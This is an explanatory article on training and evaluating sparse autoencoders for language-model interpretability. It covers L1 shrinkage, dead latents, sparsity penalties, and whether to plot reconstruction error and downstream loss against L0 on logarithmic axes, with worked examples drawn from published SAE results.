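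They then fine-tuned the decoder, along with a scaling factor for each latent, without any sparsity penalty. The encoder stayed fixed, so the same latents were active and L0 didn't change. MSE fell by 9% on average, and the increase in the language model's perplexity fell by 24%. Adjusting only the scaling factors gave reductions of 6% and 16%. In the four-latent example, restoring the true values at λ = 1 removes 75% of the error. The example exaggerates the problem because shrinkage is the only error on its active latents, while a real SAE also has missing or inaccurate directions.

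The formula was also only partly right about which latents are most affected. It predicts that weak latents lose a larger share of their activation, and fine-tuning did scale weak latents up more. But it also predicts that how often a latent is active makes no difference, whereas Wright and Sharkey found that frequently active latents needed more correction. A real SAE has more directions than dimensions, so the directions overlap and the latents don't behave independently.

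Restoring the sizes of the latents doesn't undo all the effects of an L1 penalty. In a one-layer language model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of ordinary SAEs and learned new scales and offsets for the latents. This eliminated the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to Gated SAEs. They concluded that Gated SAEs did better mostly because they had better directions.

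### Why L0 is a by-product

Even if training worked perfectly, it would find the best trade-off between MSE and L1, and L0 would be whatever resulted. To see what perfect training does guarantee, suppose that one SAE has the lowest possible loss at λ₁ and another has the lowest at a larger coefficient λ₂. Let S₁ and S₂ be their average L1 norms. Since each SAE is at least as good as the other at its own coefficient,

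MSE₁ + λ₁S₁ ≤ MSE₂ + λ₁S₂

MSE₂ + λ₂S₂ ≤ MSE₁ + λ₂S₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling the MSEs gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≤ 0, so S₂ can't be larger than S₁. The first line then implies that MSE₂ is at least as large as MSE₁. Raising λ therefore never raises the L1 norm and never lowers the error, but the argument doesn't involve L0.

Raising λ can even increase L0. In the earlier choice between two latents at 6 and 8 and ten latents at 1 each, suppose that the squared errors are 1 and 3, respectively. At λ = 0.4 the losses are 6.6 and 7.0, so using two latents gives the lower loss. At λ = 0.6 they are 9.4 and 9.0, so using ten does, which increases both L0 and the error. Over millions of inputs, ordinary cases tend to outweigh such cases, and L0 usually falls with L1. But L0 is not guaranteed to fall, and the resulting SAE is not guaranteed to have the lowest error possible at its L0.

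### Dead latents and disorderly sweeps

Training doesn't work perfectly either, and the results can be much messier than the theory. These are three ordinary SAEs from the Gated SAE paper, all with 196,608 latents and a learning rate of 0.001, for the residual stream at layer 6 of Gemma-7B:

| λ | L0 | Excess loss | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 18.1 | 0.64 | 16.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.5 | 2.00 | 5.7% |
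| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 19.0 | 1.19 | 5.1% |

The first reduction in λ nearly halved L0 and tripled the excess loss, although each reduction should have raised L0 and lowered the excess loss. The SAE with the smallest λ had about the same L0 as the one with the largest, and almost twice the excess loss. Six more SAEs, trained at a learning rate of 0.00075, didn't follow the expected pattern either. The one with the largest λ had an L0 of 25.4 and an excess loss of 0.29, and it dominated the other five.

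Most of the latents in these SAEs were dead, meaning they were never or almost never active. A latent dies when its input to the ReLU is negative on essentially all the training data. On those inputs, the ReLU's output and slope are both zero, so the latent's encoder weights receive no gradient and the latent usually stays dead.

Dead latents matter for the plot because they reduce the SAE's effective width. In the table, the first SAE has about 33,000 live latents and the third about 10,000, although both have the same nominal width. A sweep like this therefore changes both sparsity and the number of directions the SAE can use.

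This can make the curve look much flatter than it should. At layer 13 of the same model, with a learning rate of 0.00075, reducing λ from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ raised L0 from 17.5 to 101.3 but lowered the excess loss only from 0.65 to 0.60. The share of live latents also fell from 99% to 5%, so these two points alone are a poor guide to what 84 extra active latents per token are worth. Another SAE at that layer, trained at a slightly higher learning rate, had 65% of its latents alive and an excess loss of 0.36 at an L0 of only 29.5.

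It's also surprising that so many latents died at the *smaller* λ, since under the one-latent formula a smaller λ switches fewer latents off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues described latent death as unpredictable and found few patterns in which SAEs had many dead latents. They attributed the non-monotone curves in their paper to difficulties in training. Their remedy was resampling, which periodically resets latents that are almost never active. This complicated the sweeps further, because resampling itself raised both L0 and loss recovered.

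Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the L1 penalty makes dead latents likely when an SAE's directions are strongly correlated. If two latents have nearly the same direction, a tiny change in the input can switch the best L1 solution from one to the other. An SAE's encoder, a single linear layer followed by a ReLU, can't reproduce such abrupt changes. Chaudhry et al. propose adding a squared penalty on the latent activations and lowering the L1 penalty on latents that are often active.

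On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, at an L0 of about 32, 55% of latents were dead with this method and 88% with TopK. However, its explained variance was also much lower, at 0.20 against 0.51 for TopK. None of the SAEs used the usual techniques for reviving dead latents, which put TopK at a disadvantage. Gao and colleagues had up to 90% dead latents without such techniques but only 7% in their largest SAE with them. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. So correlated directions may help explain why latents die, but there are ways to keep latents alive without changing the penalty.

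### Choosing the values of λ

A value of λ that works in one paper usually won't work in another. In the one-latent formula, λ/2 is subtracted from an activation, so λ has the same units as the activations. If every activation doubles in length, λ also has to double to give the same latents and the same L0.

The effect of a given λ also depends on how the code scales the squared error. Dividing the squared error by n, as Wright and Sharkey did, has the same effect as multiplying λ by n. Chaudhry and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so the amount subtracted is λ rather than λ/2. The Gated SAE paper divided by n and, for ordinary SAEs on its larger models, also by the average length of the activations. With that second division, rescaling the activations doesn't change the λ required. Gemma-7B's residual stream has 3,072 coordinates, so a λ of 3 × 10⁻⁵ there subtracts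 about 4.6% of the average activation length from each latent.

These conventions help explain why published values vary so much. Most of the ordinary Gemma-7B SAEs had a λ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, while Minegishi and colleagues used 0.05 by default on GPT-2 small. An example in Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to the SAELens library, sets λ to 5 on normalised activations. Although 5 is 50,000 times as large as 10⁻⁴, readers can't tell from these values alone which SAE is sparser.

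The same λ gives different L0s at different layers of a model. With λ = 0.002, Wright and Sharkey got an L0 of 13 at the first layer of Pythia-70M and 81 at the last. *Normalizing sparse autoencoders* also reports large differences between layers and attributes them to differences in the length of the activations. Normalising the activations before training removes that cause, but the number of directions needed to describe the activations can still differ between layers.

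Researchers therefore have to find a suitable range by trial and error, and within that range it makes sense to space the values geometrically, multiplying λ by a fixed factor each time. The ordinary SAEs for the attention output at layer 20 of Gemma-7B show why. This was one of the orderly sweeps, with at least 78% of latents alive in every SAE:

| λ | L0 | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.3 | 0.0082 |
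| 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 32.6 | 0.0042 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 97.3 | 0.0022 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 329.7 | 0.0010 |

Each time λ halves, L0 roughly triples and the excess loss roughly halves. A sweep with equal steps in λ would therefore produce mostly sparse SAEs that are nearly identical, and leave large gaps at the other end of the curve. Lowering λ from 9 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ only raised L0 from 10.8 to 12.3, while lowering it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ raised L0 by 232.

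### Setting L0 directly or penalising it

TopK SAEs don't require a search for λ, because k sets L0 directly, and they have no L1 penalty to shrink the latents. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in Transformer Circuits that switching from L1 to either TopK or Gated SAEs significantly improved the trade-off between L0 and MSE.

BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents per input, by choosing latents across a whole batch. This would make one input's latents depend on which other inputs are in the batch, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training. They set the threshold by taking the smallest latent activation kept in each of a number of batches and averaging these values. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses exact BatchTopK in training and a fixed threshold afterwards. L0 on new text can then differ from k, especially if the text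 is unlike the training data, so it still has to be measured.

JumpReLU SAEs keep the penalty but apply it to L0 itself. A latent with true activation x adds x² to the loss if it is left off, and λ if it is switched on at its true value. It should be on whenever x is greater than √λ, and shrinking it would not reduce the penalty. With the true activations of 3, 1, 0.4 and 0.1 from earlier, λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 4 leave three, two and one latents active, with squared errors of 0.01, 0.17 and 1.17. These are the lowest possible errors at each L0. A real JumpReLU SAE only approximates them, because its directions overlap and training relies on estimated gradients for the thresholds.

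The researcher still can't choose L0 in advance, though. Bussmann and colleagues needed JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 close to 64, 32 and 16 to compare with their own. They used penalties of 0.0008, 0.0018 and 0.004 on GPT-2 small, and 0.001, 0.005 and 0.02 on Gemma 2 2B. The same fourfold reduction in L0 therefore took a fivefold increase in the penalty on GPT-2 small and a 20-fold increase on Gemma 2 2B. The penalty also has different units from an L1 coefficient. If the activations double in length, the penalty on L0 has to quadruple, because squared error quadruples and the number of active latents stays the same.

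### Changing L0 after training

Each point on these curves requires training a separate SAE. Training one SAE and varying how many latents it uses at test time takes less compute. This can be done either by keeping only the k′ largest latents on each input or by zeroing every latent below some threshold. The weights stay the same, so the resulting curve describes one SAE rather than a training method.

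A TopK SAE's error rises gradually as latents are removed below the k it was trained with. The error also gets worse with many more than k latents, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a kind of overfitting to the training value of k. The extra latents were never active together with the others during training, so they were not trained to improve the others' reconstruction. Adding a second loss for the reconstruction from the largest 4k latents, with a weight of one eighth, fixed the problem at every number of latents k′ they tested, but made the reconstruction at k itself slightly worse.

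Gao and colleagues found that training with a low L1 penalty and keeping only the largest latents at test time sometimes worked better than training with a higher penalty that gave a similar L0. The four-latent example suggests why. At λ = 0.2, the latent activations are 2.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0. Keeping only the largest gives a squared error of 1.18, compared with 5.17 for the SAE with λ = 4, and keeping the two largest gives 0.19, compared with 0.67. The low penalty shrinks the activations only slightly, and discarding the small ones afterwards doesn't shrink the large ones. A sweep over λ can therefore make an L1-trained dictionary of directions look worse than it is.

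In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a single SAE to work at every L0 up to 128. Their loss averages the squared errors of reconstructions that use only the largest latent, the largest two, and so on up to the largest 128. On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately at 32, 64 and 128. Each training step took about as long as it does for an ordinary TopK SAE, because one running sum over the latents gives all 128 reconstructions.

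They also investigated why ordinary SAEs do poorly when k is reduced. They lowered k from 128, the training value, to 64 and 32, and counted the latents that were active less than once in 100,000 tokens. The number grew much faster for TopK and BatchTopK than for their own SAE. Many latents in the ordinary SAEs evidently rank among the top 128 sometimes but almost never among the top 32. Along a test-time curve, one of these SAEs therefore has fewer usable latents as it gets sparser, and it can perform worse than an SAE trained at the lower k.

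A more radical change is to discard the encoder as well. The Gated SAE paper calls this inference-time optimisation. It keeps the decoder's directions and searches for the best way to reconstruct each activation with a given number of them. An exact search would be intractable, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a greedy algorithm called gradient pursuit:

1. Find the direction that best matches the part of the activation not yet reconstructed.
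2. Add it to the set of active directions, and adjust the sizes of all the active ones to reduce the error.
3. Repeat until the set reaches the target L0.

They ran this on decoders from SAEs trained at many different sparsity levels. At a target L0 of 10, decoders from SAEs with a training L0 of about 100 did better than those from SAEs trained at about 10. At a target of 30, the best decoder from an ordinary SAE also came from one with an L0 near 100. A high λ thus seems to damage the directions as well as shrink the latents. Another possible explanation, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, is that ordinary SAEs have many very weakly active latents, which count fully towards L0 but contribute little. An SAE with a measured L0 of 100 may therefore rely on far fewer latents.

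*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that an SAE's simple encoder can't always find the correct sparse solution, even in cases where a better algorithm can. But lowering the error with a search algorithm doesn't necessarily improve interpretability. Bricken and colleagues argued that a language model is unlikely to use features that only an iterative search can recover, because its own layers have to read them with operations much like those of an SAE's encoder. If they are right, some of the extra accuracy comes from combinations of directions that the model doesn't use.

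## What do logarithmic axes do to a plot of error against L0?

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 100 to 200. On a linear axis, the second step would be ten times as long. Changing the axis doesn't change which SAE is sparser or which has the lower error, so the frontier contains the same SAEs either way. But it can greatly change the shape of the curve, which readers often use to judge whether extra latents are still worth having.

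The choice between a log and a linear axis matters most for L0, because L0 often covers a wide range. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and ordinary SAEs on a log axis from an L0 of 2 to 200. The left half of that axis covers 2 to 20, which would take up only 9% of a linear axis with the same ends.

### The four combinations of axes

Each axis can be linear or logarithmic, which gives four possible plots, and a different kind of function is a straight line on each. In the table, E is the error, k is L0, and a, b and p are positive constants. The values in the last two columns come from extending a straight line through two invented SAEs, one with an L0 of 32 and an error of 0.40, the other with an L0 of 64 and an error of 0.32.

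| Axes | Function that looks straight | What a straight line means | E at k = 128 | E at k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | E = a − bk | Each extra latent removes the same amount of error | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| Log L0, linear error | E = a − b ln k | Each doubling of L0 removes the same amount of error | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Linear L0, log error | E = a e^(−bk) | Each extra latent removes the same share of the remaining error | 0.20 | 0.08 |
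| Both log | E = a k^(−p) | Each doubling of L0 removes the same share of the remaining error | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Error can't be negative, so the first line can't extend to an L0 of 256. The second reaches zero at an L0 of 1,024, and the other two never do.

The function in the last row is a power law. Taking logs of both sides gives

ln E = ln a − p ln k

which is a straight line with slope −p. On these axes a vertical gap between two curves is a ratio of errors, and a horizontal gap is a ratio of L0s. Multiplying every error by the same number moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. MSE and FVU therefore give the same curve at different heights, provided that FVU is the ratio of averages. Explained variance does not work the same way. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.99 is a factor of only 1.1 and barely shows on a log axis, although the unexplained part has fallen tenfold.

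The slope also determines how a vertical gap between two lines (less error at the same L0) converts into a horizontal one (fewer latents at the same error). If two parallel lines have a slope of −0.5 and one has 10% less error at every L0, it reaches any given error with 19% fewer latents. With a slope of −0.16, the same 10% gap means 48% fewer latents.

### A worked example

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations. It gives the FVU as a function of k and the width, written here as M (their paper uses n):

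L(M, k) = exp(α + β₁ ln k + β₂ ln M + γ ln k ln M) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

The fitted values are α = −0.50, β₁ = 0.26, β₂ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. For a width of 131,072, ln M is 11.78. The power of k in the first term is then 0.26 − 0.042 × 11.78 = −0.235, and the formula simplifies to

L = 0.496 k^(−0.235) + 0.267 k^(−0.085)

Gao and colleagues plot the fit at sparsity levels of k = 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, so the values below don't extrapolate beyond that range.

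| k | First term | Second term | Error | Error relative to previous row | Error removed per extra latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 | | |
| 64 | 0.187 | 0.188 | 0.374 | 0.89 | 0.0014 |
| 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 | 0.90 | 0.0006 |
| 256 | 0.135 | 0.167 | 0.302 | 0.90 | 0.0003 |
| 512 | 0.115 | 0.157 | 0.272 | 0.90 | 0.0001 |

Each fourfold increase in k multiplies the error by 0.80 or 0.81, so each doubling removes about a tenth of the remaining error. Rounding in the published coefficients could alone shift the error at k = 512 by up to about 0.01. With both axes logarithmic, the five points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about −0.16. At that slope, halving the error would take roughly 76 times as many active latents.

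The slope depends on the width because γ is negative. At a width of 16,384, quadrupling k multiplies the error by about 0.84. The lines for the two widths spread apart as k grows, so the wider SAE has 17% less error at k = 32 but 25% less at k = 512.

Most of the straightening in this example comes from the log scale on L0. The errors span a factor of only 1.5, and a log axis differs little from a linear one over such a short range. If only L0 is on a log scale, the middle point lies below the line joining the two ends by about 7% of the plot's height, compared with 1% when both axes are logarithmic. Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide that difference. A few points that look straight on log-log axes are therefore weak evidence that the error follows a power law rather than the formula in the second row of the first table, in which each doubling of L0 removes a fixed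 amount of error.

### Why an elbow is a poor guide to the right L0

On linear axes, the same five points seem to have an elbow. The curve falls steeply and then flattens, because a latent added between an L0 of 32 and 64 removes about 12 times as much error as one added between 256 and 512. A reader might choose the L0 at the elbow on the grounds that latents beyond it contribute little.

But the elbow moves when the range of the plot changes. A common way to locate one is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and find the point on the curve that is farthest below it. Applied to the fitted formula, this method gives:

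| Range of k on the plot | Position of the elbow |
|---|---|
| 32 to 128 | 68 |
| 32 to 256 | 104 |
| 32 to 512 | 163 |
| 128 to 512 | 273 |

All four elbows come from one smooth curve. A researcher who trained SAEs up to k = 128 would pick an L0 of about 68, and one who continued to 512 would pick more than twice that. The elbow moves because a power law has the same shape at every scale. If we multiply every L0 by ten and rescale the error axis to fit, we get the original curve back, so no point on it is special.

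The diminishing returns are real, but they set in gradually, with no natural place to stop.

A genuine preferred L0 could produce a change in the curve at a point that doesn't depend on how the axes are drawn. Suppose that every activation were a sum of exactly 40 features of equal size, with directions at right angles. A perfect SAE with an L0 of k would have an FVU of 1 − k/40 up to k = 40, and zero after that. Any linear plot that included k = 40 would show a bend there, and on a log error axis the curve would drop off the bottom of the plot as k approached 40. The early plot by Cunningham and colleagues had no knee.

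Even if there is a correct L0, the error curve may not reveal it. *Sparse but Wrong* (2026) argues that there is one, and that an SAE fails to separate the model's features if L0 is too high or too low. When L0 is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features because this improves its reconstruction. At L0 values below the correct one, the error is therefore lower than it would be with the right features, which would tend to make any elbow in the curve less sharp.

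### Why error might follow a power law

Mathematicians study a simpler version of this problem under the name of best k-term approximation. Suppose again that the directions are at right angles, and sort the contributions to one activation from largest to smallest. If the j-th largest has size j^(−s), the best reconstruction with k latents keeps the first k contributions. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest:

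error = Σ j^(−2s) over all j > k ≈ k^(1−2s) / (2s − 1)

for any s above ½. This is a power law in k with p = 2s − 1. A slope of −0.16 corresponds to s = 0.58. The tenth-largest contribution would then be 26% as large as the largest, and the hundredth would still be 7% as large. The curve is shallow because each activation has a long tail of small contributions, and together they hold much of its variance.

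If each contribution were instead smaller than the last by a constant percentage, such as 10%, the error would fall exponentially, and the curve would be straight with a linear L0 axis and a log error axis. So a power law in the error requires something close to a power law in the sizes of the contributions.

Gao and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this. They defined a latent's importance as its average squared activation, which is roughly how much it reduces MSE, and found that the logarithm of importance looked a bit more like a Laplace distribution than a Gaussian. A Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and if the log of a quantity has an exponential tail, the quantity itself has a power-law tail. But this evidence describes how latents differ across a whole dataset, while the argument above depends on the sizes of the contributions within a single activation. Real SAE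 directions also overlap. A power law is therefore plausible but not guaranteed.

### What bends the line

Gao and colleagues fitted a sum of two power laws, which is never quite straight on log-log axes. The steeper term matters more at low k and the shallower one at high k, so the curve flattens towards the right. Here the effect is tiny. The slope changes from −0.164 at k = 32 to −0.148 at k = 512, and the error at k = 128 is only 0.5% below the straight line joining the ends.

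The second term is the irreducible error, which would remain however wide the SAE became. It accounts for 47% of the error at k = 32 and 58% at k = 512. It still falls as k rises, so it tilts the line slightly rather than flattening it completely.

Gao and colleagues initially expected no irreducible error, since an arbitrarily large SAE could reconstruct its inputs perfectly, but adding a term for it made the fit substantially better. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that SAEs improve more slowly on the less structured ones. To test this, they trained SAEs on Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's activations. Error scaled as width to the power −0.04 on the noise, compared with about −0.26 on the real activations.

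Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) provide separate evidence for such a component in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They fitted the best linear map from an activation to the SAE's error on it, and studied the "nonlinear error" that this map couldn't predict. In a middle layer of both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAE got wider at a fixed L0, but fell as L0 rose. The second term in the fitted formula behaves the same way. Choosing the active latents with gradient pursuit reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause.

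An error that stays the same at every L0 would bend the line far more. Suppose a researcher leaves the first position of each text out of training but includes it in the test set. The SAEs may all do badly on the huge activations there, which would add a similar amount of error to every point. If the true error is 0.5 k^(−0.5) and the added constant is 0.15, the totals at k = 32, 128 and 512 are 0.238, 0.194 and 0.172. The first fourfold increase in k then removes 19% of the error and the second only 11%, although each would remove half without the constant. Subtracting 0.15 would make the line straight again, but a researcher has to estimate that number from the data. With only three points, a power law plus a constant can fit almost any smoothly flattening curve exactly, so a good fit would not show that the estimate is right.

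The line bends the other way, downwards, as k approaches the number of dimensions, because reconstruction then becomes trivial. If activations have equal variance in each of 768 orthogonal directions and are reconstructed from a fixed set of k of those directions, the FVU is 1 − k/768. It falls from 0.875 at k = 96 to 0.75 at 192, 0.5 at 384 and zero at 768. Each doubling of k removes a larger share of the remaining error than the one before, so the curve gets steeper on log-log axes.

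Gao and colleagues restrict their formula to small k for this reason. On GPT-2 small, they found that many of their trends between k and error bent significantly at high k. At about the same point, around k = 256, some SAEs began to rely on latents active on a large share of inputs. This was especially clear at k = 512, where widening the SAE also had much less effect on the error. Such SAEs may be approaching a solution like principal component analysis, which uses the same few high-variance directions for every input. A bend at high k can therefore reflect a change in what the SAE has learned.

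Frequently active latents can also affect the sparse end of the line. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same few latents, active on roughly 40%, 35%, 30% and 20% of tokens. Together they make up about 1.25 of the active latents on an average token, which would be almost a third of them at k = 4 but only 1% at k = 128. If those latents mainly track things like position in the text, an SAE with a very small k has noticeably fewer latents left for everything else, and the left end of the line will be steeper.

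### Is a straight line a sign of good training?

Some researchers expect a plot of log L0 against log unexplained variance to be a straight line, and treat a clear bend as a hint that the SAEs are substantially undertrained. The Gao formula gives this rule some support, since its curve at a fixed width is almost perfectly straight over a 16-fold range of k. A noticeable bend in that range probably has a cause other than the formula's mixture of two power laws.

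Undertraining is a plausible cause, because it affects sparse SAEs more. With 131,072 latents, an average latent is active on one token in 4,096 at k = 32 and on one in 256 at k = 512. Over 10 million training tokens, it is therefore active about 2,400 times at k = 32 and 39,000 times at k = 512. If all the SAEs in a sweep are trained on the same small amount of data, those at the sparse end may have errors that are too high, which would make the line too steep there.

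However, a constant error also makes a curve steep on the left and flat on the right, as do frequently active latents at very low L0. Uneven numbers of dead latents across a sweep can bend the curve in almost any direction, as the ordinary Gemma-7B SAEs showed.

A straight line doesn't show that training went well, either. If training too briefly raises every error by 20%, the line moves up but stays straight. Shrinkage from an L1 penalty can also raise the line without bending it. Suppose again that the sorted contributions have size j^(−s). A penalty that leaves k latents active has to subtract about k^(−s) from each, the size of the smallest one left. This adds k × k^(−2s) = k^(1−2s) to the squared error, which is the same power of k as in the error from the missing latents. The total is 2s times the best possible error at every L0. With s = 0.58, the L1-trained SAEs would have 16% more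 error than necessary at every L0, and the line would still be straight.

A bend is therefore a reason to investigate, and the most direct test for undertraining is to train some of the SAEs for longer and see whether their points move. Wider SAEs also need more data. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as width to the power 0.6 on GPT-2 small and 0.65 on GPT-4. At those rates, an SAE eight times as wide would need about 3.5 to 4 times as many tokens, so a training run long enough for one curve on a plot can be too short for another.

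### What log axes make harder to see

On a log error axis, equal ratios take up equal distances. A fall from 0.010 to 0.005 looks as large as a fall from 0.40 to 0.20, although the second removes 40 times as much error. A difference too small to matter in practice can therefore look like a major improvement near the bottom of the plot, while a large difference near the top can look minor. For example, when FVU falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the autoencoder explains another tenth of the total variance, but the fall covers less than a third as much of the axis as one from 0.010 to 0.005.

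A log axis can't show zero or negative values. The SAE from earlier that copies every neuron into two latents has no error, so it would be missing from the plot, as would an SAE with an L0 of zero or a negative excess loss. The bottom of a log error axis is also arbitrary, so readers have to read the numbers to tell how far the best SAE is from a perfect reconstruction. On a linear axis that starts at zero, they can see that distance.

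On a log axis, the mean error of several training runs can appear too close to the worst runs. For example, if two runs have errors of 0.10 and 0.40, their mean is 0.25, but the point halfway between them on the axis is 0.20.

Log axes can change whether a point is above or below the straight line between two others, which matters when a researcher could combine two SAEs. Take A, B and D from the first example, with L0s of 20, 50 and 120 and errors of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.12. Using A on a random 70% of inputs and D on the rest gives an average L0 of 50 and an average error of 0.246. On linear axes, every such mixture lies on the straight line from A to D, and B is below that line because its error is lower than that of the mixture with the same L0. On log-log axes, the straight line from A to D passes through an error of 0.188 at an L0 of 50. B is above this line, so it looks like a weak point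 on the curve even though no mixture of A and D can match it.

Equal steps along a log L0 axis add different numbers of latents for a person to read. Going from an L0 of 32 to 64 adds 32 active latents to a typical input, while going from 256 to 512 adds 256. In the Gao formula, both steps remove about a tenth of the remaining error, so they look almost identical on log-log axes. But a person explaining a single activation would have eight times as many extra latents to examine in the step from 256 to 512, for a smaller absolute reduction in error.

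## Should downstream loss be put on a log scale?

MSE and FVU fall to zero when a reconstruction is perfect, but downstream loss doesn't, because the language model makes prediction errors even without an SAE. The question of whether to take the logarithm of downstream loss came up in 2024 in the comments on a short LessWrong post.

In *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, Bostock (2024) proposed a new way to plot SAE results. A commenter replied that plots of MSE or downstream loss against L0 were much easier to interpret with both axes logarithmic. Bostock agreed about L0 and MSE, but found it odd to take the log of a cross-entropy loss, which is "already log-ish". Bostock had also tried log plots over a very broad range of L1 coefficients, and they generally looked worse than the ones in the post. The suggestion in reply was to subtract the original model's loss first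 and take the log of the remainder, the excess loss. The same reply added that taking the log of a language model's loss is fine in general, since scaling-law researchers do it all the time.

Whether to take a log and whether to subtract the original loss first are separate choices, and the second turns out to matter more.

### Raw loss and excess loss at one layer

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained eight ordinary SAEs with a learning rate of 0.00075 on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B. The table shows the four SAEs in which at least 92% of latents were alive. In the other four, at most 36% were alive. The original model's loss was 2.5426.

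| L0 | Loss with SAE | Excess loss | Excess as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 3.9277 | 1.3851 | 35% |
| 13.8 | 3.6204 | 1.0778 | 30% |
| 16.0 | 3.4835 | 0.9409 | 27% |
| 46.4 | 2.8922 | 0.3496 | 12% |

Here are the slopes between neighbouring points when both axes are logarithmic:

| Range of L0 | Slope of log excess loss | Slope of log raw loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 to 13.8 | −0.89 | −0.29 |
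| 13.8 to 16.0 | −0.92 | −0.26 |
| 16.0 to 46.4 | −0.93 | −0.17 |

On log-log axes, the excess loss is close to a straight line. Its slope over the three sparsest SAEs is about −0.90, so doubling L0 removes about 46% of the excess loss. The raw loss has a slope of about −0.28 over the same SAEs, and its line flattens as L0 rises. A reader who saw only the raw losses would think that extra active latents helped much less, and that their benefit was shrinking quickly.

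The flattening comes from the 2.5426 that every SAE's loss includes. If the excess loss is E and the original loss is c, then

slope of log(c + E) = slope of log E × E / (c + E)

At an L0 of 10.4, the excess makes up 35% of the loss, so the raw slope is about a third of the excess slope. At an L0 of 46.4, the excess makes up 12%, so the raw slope is about an eighth of the excess slope. As the SAEs improve, the raw slope approaches zero even if each doubling of L0 still removes the same share of the excess.

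The raw slope also depends on how predictable the test text is. If the model's original loss had been 1.5426 and the SAEs had still added the same amounts to it, the raw slope over the three sparsest SAEs would have been −0.38 instead of −0.28.

This may also explain why Bostock's log plots looked bad over a broad range of L1 coefficients. When the coefficient is very high, almost no latents are active. The SAE gives nearly the same output for every token, and raising the coefficient further can't make the loss much worse. When the coefficient is very low, the loss is close to the original model's. A log plot of raw loss is therefore flat at both ends and steep only in the middle. Subtracting the original model's loss straightens the curve at low coefficients but leaves it flat at high ones.

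### Is it a problem to take the log of a log?

Bostock was right that cross-entropy is already logarithmic, since it is the log of perplexity. Plotting raw loss on a linear axis is the same as plotting perplexity on a log axis, so a second log seems unnecessary.

The excess loss is the difference between two such logs, so it is the log of a ratio. An excess of E means that the SAE multiplies the model's perplexity by e^E. When E is small, e^E is approximately 1 + E, so an excess of 0.001 raises perplexity by about 0.1% and an excess of 0.01 raises it by about 1%. For a fairly good SAE, the excess loss is therefore close to an ordinary percentage error, and taking its log is as reasonable as taking the log of MSE. The approximation fails for poor SAEs. An excess of 1.3851 multiplies perplexity by about four, a rise of about 300%, whereas the approximation gives 139%.

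Excess loss also has a meaningful zero, the point where the SAE does no damage on average. Raw loss is zero only if the model predicts every token correctly with certainty, which no SAE can be expected to achieve. Ratios of raw losses are therefore a poor way to compare SAEs. For example, the raw loss at an L0 of 46.4 is 74% of the raw loss at 10.4, but the excess loss is only a quarter as large.

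Scaling-law research supports the commenter's version of the log plot. *Leon Lang's Shortform* describes the usual test of whether scaling still works, which is to subtract the irreducible entropy of the text from the loss, plot the remainder on log-log axes, and see whether the line is still straight. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* uses "shifted" power laws, which hold once a constant has been subtracted from each loss, to relate the losses of models trained on different datasets. Gao and colleagues also subtracted the original model's loss when they compared downstream loss with MSE.

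There is also a precedent for taking the log of a quantity that is already a log. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that the log of a model's accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training compute. Plotting that relationship as a straight line requires taking the log of minus the log of accuracy. Like excess loss, minus the log of accuracy measures the distance from a perfect result, since it is zero when every answer is right.

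SAE researchers can measure the constant directly, by running the original model once without the SAE. Scaling-law researchers have to estimate theirs, the irreducible entropy of text, by fitting a curve, and a poor estimate bends the line. The runs with and without the SAE have to use the same text because the excess loss can be very small. At the attention output of layer 20, the ordinary SAEs had excess losses between 0.001 and 0.009, so a difference of 0.1 in loss between two samples of text would be at least ten times the excess loss.

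### Loss recovered on a log axis

A paper that reports only loss recovered can still support a log plot. One minus the loss recovered is the excess loss divided by D, the excess loss from ablation, so

log(1 − loss recovered) = log(excess loss) − log D

D is the same for every SAE at one site, so dividing excess loss by D moves every point on the log plot up or down by the same amount. At layer 20's residual stream, D is 19.5891 − 2.5426 = 17.0465. The four SAEs in the table leave 8.13%, 6.32%, 5.52% and 2.05% of the loss unrecovered, and the slopes between them are still −0.89, −0.92 and −0.93.

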